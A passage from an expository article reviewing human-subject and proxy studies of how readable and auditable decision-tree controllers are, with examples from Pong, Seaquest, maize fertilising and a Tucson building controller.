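In all four tasks, the most important factor was how far down the tree a participant had to read. When participants classified an animal, reading further took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not lead to more mistakes. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, although the differences were too small to rule out chance.

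Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measuring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. If each weight is the share of decisions that a leaf handles, the sum is the average number of tests per decision:

$$\bar d = \sum_i p_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the depth of leaf $i$ and $p_i$ is its share of decisions. Suppose a tree has 100 leaves. One is two tests deep and handles 90 percent of decisions, while the other 99 are eight tests deep on average and are used about equally often. Then $\bar d$ is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6, so an operator who follows the controller through an ordinary day reads an average of fewer than three tests per decision. But an auditor who has to approve the tree must also read the 99 rarely used leaves, some of which may apply only in an emergency.

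### Does a simpler model help people catch mistakes?

Lage, Chen and colleagues (*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, 2019) tested people on rule sets that varied in their type of complexity. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than extra length did, and repeated terms had the least effect. A rule that refers to "peak mode" may take longer to apply than one that spells out the hours, if the reader has to look up the definition each time.

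*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant experiments on whether people catch a model's mistakes. About 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features, and only some of them could see the model's coefficients. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

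This result weakens the assumption that people who can simulate a model will also notice when it is wrong. It does not refute Rudin's argument for readable models, because the participants judged one price at a time and did not inspect the model in advance. An engineer who reviews a tree for a week before installing it may find faults an operator would miss during a shift.

A small tree can make a fault visible. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues extracted a tree with six tests for the video game Pong. One test used the opponent's vertical position instead of the ball's. The two positions were 99.9 percent correlated during training, so the tree played well, but this kind of dependence makes a policy fail in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, and the tree then played well in both versions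 without retraining. A building controller could have the same fault if it used the wrong one of two thermometers that normally agree.

The researchers knew to look for this fault from earlier work on Pong. They also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods. Their own trees scored highest for how easily people could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. These scores recorded opinions about readability, so a better test would have been to give the practitioners the faulty tree and count how many found the fault.

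None of these experiments used plant or grid operators, and the most demanding reading tasks had trees far smaller than the one for Tucson.

### Computer time as a stand-in for human judgement

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually count leaves, nodes or symbols instead. These counts are hard to compare across types of controller, since a weight in a neural network is not equivalent to a leaf in a tree. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that apply to any policy. The time a computer takes to calculate an action stands in for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the size of the program in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy.

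Time and size correspond to different parts of Lipton's simulatability, so a deep tree can score well on time but badly on size. A linear law or a neural network uses nearly all of its weights in every decision, so its time and size tend to rise together.

A program's speed can depend on factors unrelated to its readability. In the 2024 work, trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per decision in a standard software library and 79 microseconds when the researchers rewrote them as plain Python programs. The logic was the same, so the threefold difference came entirely from the software.

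To remove such differences, the researchers "unfold" each policy into a plain program that does one calculation at a time. For the mountain car, a linear policy becomes three weighted sums, one for each possible action, and two comparisons to find the largest. Following it by hand takes six multiplications, six additions and the two comparisons. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost identical scores even when one had many more parameters than another.

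The study distilled existing neural networks into linear laws, ordinary trees, trees that test combinations of readings, and small neural networks. Counting different sizes separately, these made 15 classes of policy. The researchers produced roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 of them for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They ran the best policy of each class on 100 new episodes per task and compared its return with its two readability scores.

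No class of policy gave the best trade-off on every task. On the moon-landing task, a small neural network did best, and simplifying policies did not reduce return until they became very simple. On Pong, a tree gave the best trade-off, and policies below a certain level of readability did not solve the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise. However, the Atari results come from only about 1 percent of the policies, and the larger networks may have done badly on Pong because of how the researchers trained them.

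Tasks with many inputs were the hardest. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and the HalfCheetah robot, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a game with 180 inputs. The researchers also trained a model to predict the readability scores of good policies from features of the task. The number of inputs accounted for 81 percent of the feature importance when readability was measured by computing time, and 36 percent when it was measured by size. A plant with 50 sensors may therefore need a less readable controller than most benchmarks do, unless an engineer can leave out some sensors.

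In a further check of the measures, using 500 random questions per task, the time a program needed to verify small neural networks rose exponentially as the networks became less readable by either measure. The check covered only networks because trees require different verification software.

### What the stand-ins leave out

Kohler and colleagues support their measures by comparing them with earlier studies of human readers, and recruited no new participants. Trees are easier to follow than neural networks when measured by computing time, which agrees with those studies. A network can be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by program size, which agrees with Lipton's suggestion about deep trees. The two measures can reasonably give different rankings because they stand for different tasks, but the comparison is a weak test because either ranking would have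 matched an earlier view. Nobody checked whether halving a policy's computing time halves the time a person needs to follow it.

Measures such as run time and rule length also do not show whether a rule makes sense. The rule "if the room is below 20°C, turn the heating on" is almost the same length as the same rule ending in "off", and a computer runs both in about the same time, but the second would leave a cold room unheated. Such measures may predict how long an audit takes, but not how many faults the auditor would find.

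Counting bytes can penalise a change that helps the reader. For example, renaming an input from "s0" to "room temperature" makes the program longer but easier to understand.

Alex Freitas argued in a 2014 position paper on comprehensible models that a model's content can matter more than its size, so people may find a large tree with familiar attributes easier to read than a small tree with obscure ones. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* uses the number of leaves as its measure but accepts this objection, and calls for user studies of which measures match human understanding.

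A tree for fertilising maize illustrates Freitas's point. A human expert's policy was to apply fertiliser three times, on fixed days after planting. Kohler and colleagues distilled it into a tree with five tests that chose the same actions as the expert every time. One test subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and another subtracts the weight of the plants. These differences have no obvious physical meaning, because the quantities are in different units. An agricultural expert confirmed that the tree relied on sensible inputs, but a farmer could follow the three dates more easily, even though the tree is short.

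A test that combines two quantities is easy to read when they are related, as room and outdoor temperatures are. Engineers can keep derived inputs readable by stating their units and allowing only those an operator would recognise, such as the difference between supply and return water temperatures.

Repeated tests make a tree look more complicated than it is. A tree with 1,646 leaves must have at least one path with 11 or more tests, because ten levels allow only 1,024 leaves. The Tucson controller has six inputs, so that path must test at least one of them more than once. A reader might read "outdoor temperature above 5°C", "at most 20°C", "at most 12°C" and "above 8°C" before realising that the leaf applies between 8 and 12°C. A program can rewrite every path with a single range per input without changing how the controller behaves. No rule would then have more than six conditions, but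 the auditor would still have 1,646 rules to read.

### Auditing a tree that keeps changing

An audit applies only to the version of the tree that the auditor read. Suppose that testing outdoor temperature first correctly separates 901 of 1,000 training records, while testing cooling load first separates 899. CART therefore puts outdoor temperature at the top. After another month of data, cooling load may separate slightly more records, in which case CART would put it at the top and might choose different tests throughout the rest of the tree. Every written rule could change even if most of the plant's decisions stayed the same, so an operator who had learned the old tree would have to learn the new one from the beginning.

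A program can compare the old and new trees so that the auditor doesn't have to reread everything. Wherever a box from one tree overlaps a box from the other, the program checks whether the actions differ. Two nine-leaf trees have at most 81 such overlaps. Two trees of the Tucson size could have up to 2.7 million, which a computer can still check quickly. The auditor then reads only the conditions under which the controller would behave differently, though a long list of small differences could be as tiring to read as the tree itself.

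Small edits are easier to review than retraining. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, the program records each cut it makes to a tree and the measured effect on reward, so a person can review the changes one at a time. Engineers can also add a rule at the top that overrides everything below it. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game's score gave the trained policies no incentive to bring them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line to a 32-node tree that made the submarine go up if it had collected a diver. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The researchers could do this without understanding the rest of the tree, but each override makes some of the old rules unreachable, so a tree with many overrides is harder to read.

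### Is there a numerical limit?

The experiments do not support any limit on the number of leaves when a person only has to trace a single decision. Participants classified animals correctly almost every time, even when the answer was seven tests deep, and a person tracing a decision can ignore most of the tree. Someone could probably trace a decision through the Tucson tree too, although its longest path is deeper than any tested and would take longer to follow.

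Predicting what a controller will do across a range of conditions requires reading more of the tree. The closest task in the experiments was checking a statement against the tree, which people did with 96 percent accuracy for trees of up to 11 leaves. Each of the three Turin trees is within that range, but their combined size is not. Cho and Park (2021) say that building operators can interpret and directly apply rules from a tree at most four levels deep, which has at most 16 leaves. This is plausible because such a tree is only slightly larger than those in the experiments. They also required every leaf to cover at least 100 records, which keeps a tree short partly by leaving rare situations without their own rules. The Tucson tree is about 150 times as large as the largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues tested, so their results are not evidence that people could predict its behaviour.

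Even 11 leaves may be too many for a single reader to check for faults. If a student finds an unusual property 64 percent of the time, two students working independently would both miss it about 13 percent of the time. In practice, they would probably both miss it more often, because a rule that misleads one reader is likely to mislead another.

Reading a sample of a large tree's leaves is likely to reveal only common faults. The automatic check found 88 faulty leaves in the Tucson tree. An auditor who read 100 leaves at random would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one, and could then look for others like it. If the tree had only one faulty leaf, the chance of seeing it would be 6 percent. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a fault on reading it.

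Limiting a decision tree to, say, 20 leaves can be a sensible precaution, but no firm experimental evidence supports that number as a safety limit. A plant owner could find a limit for its own staff by putting known faults into trees of 10, 50 and 200 leaves and counting how many the operators find in an hour. The trees should use the plant's real sensor names, and some should contain no faults, to measure how often operators reject good rules.
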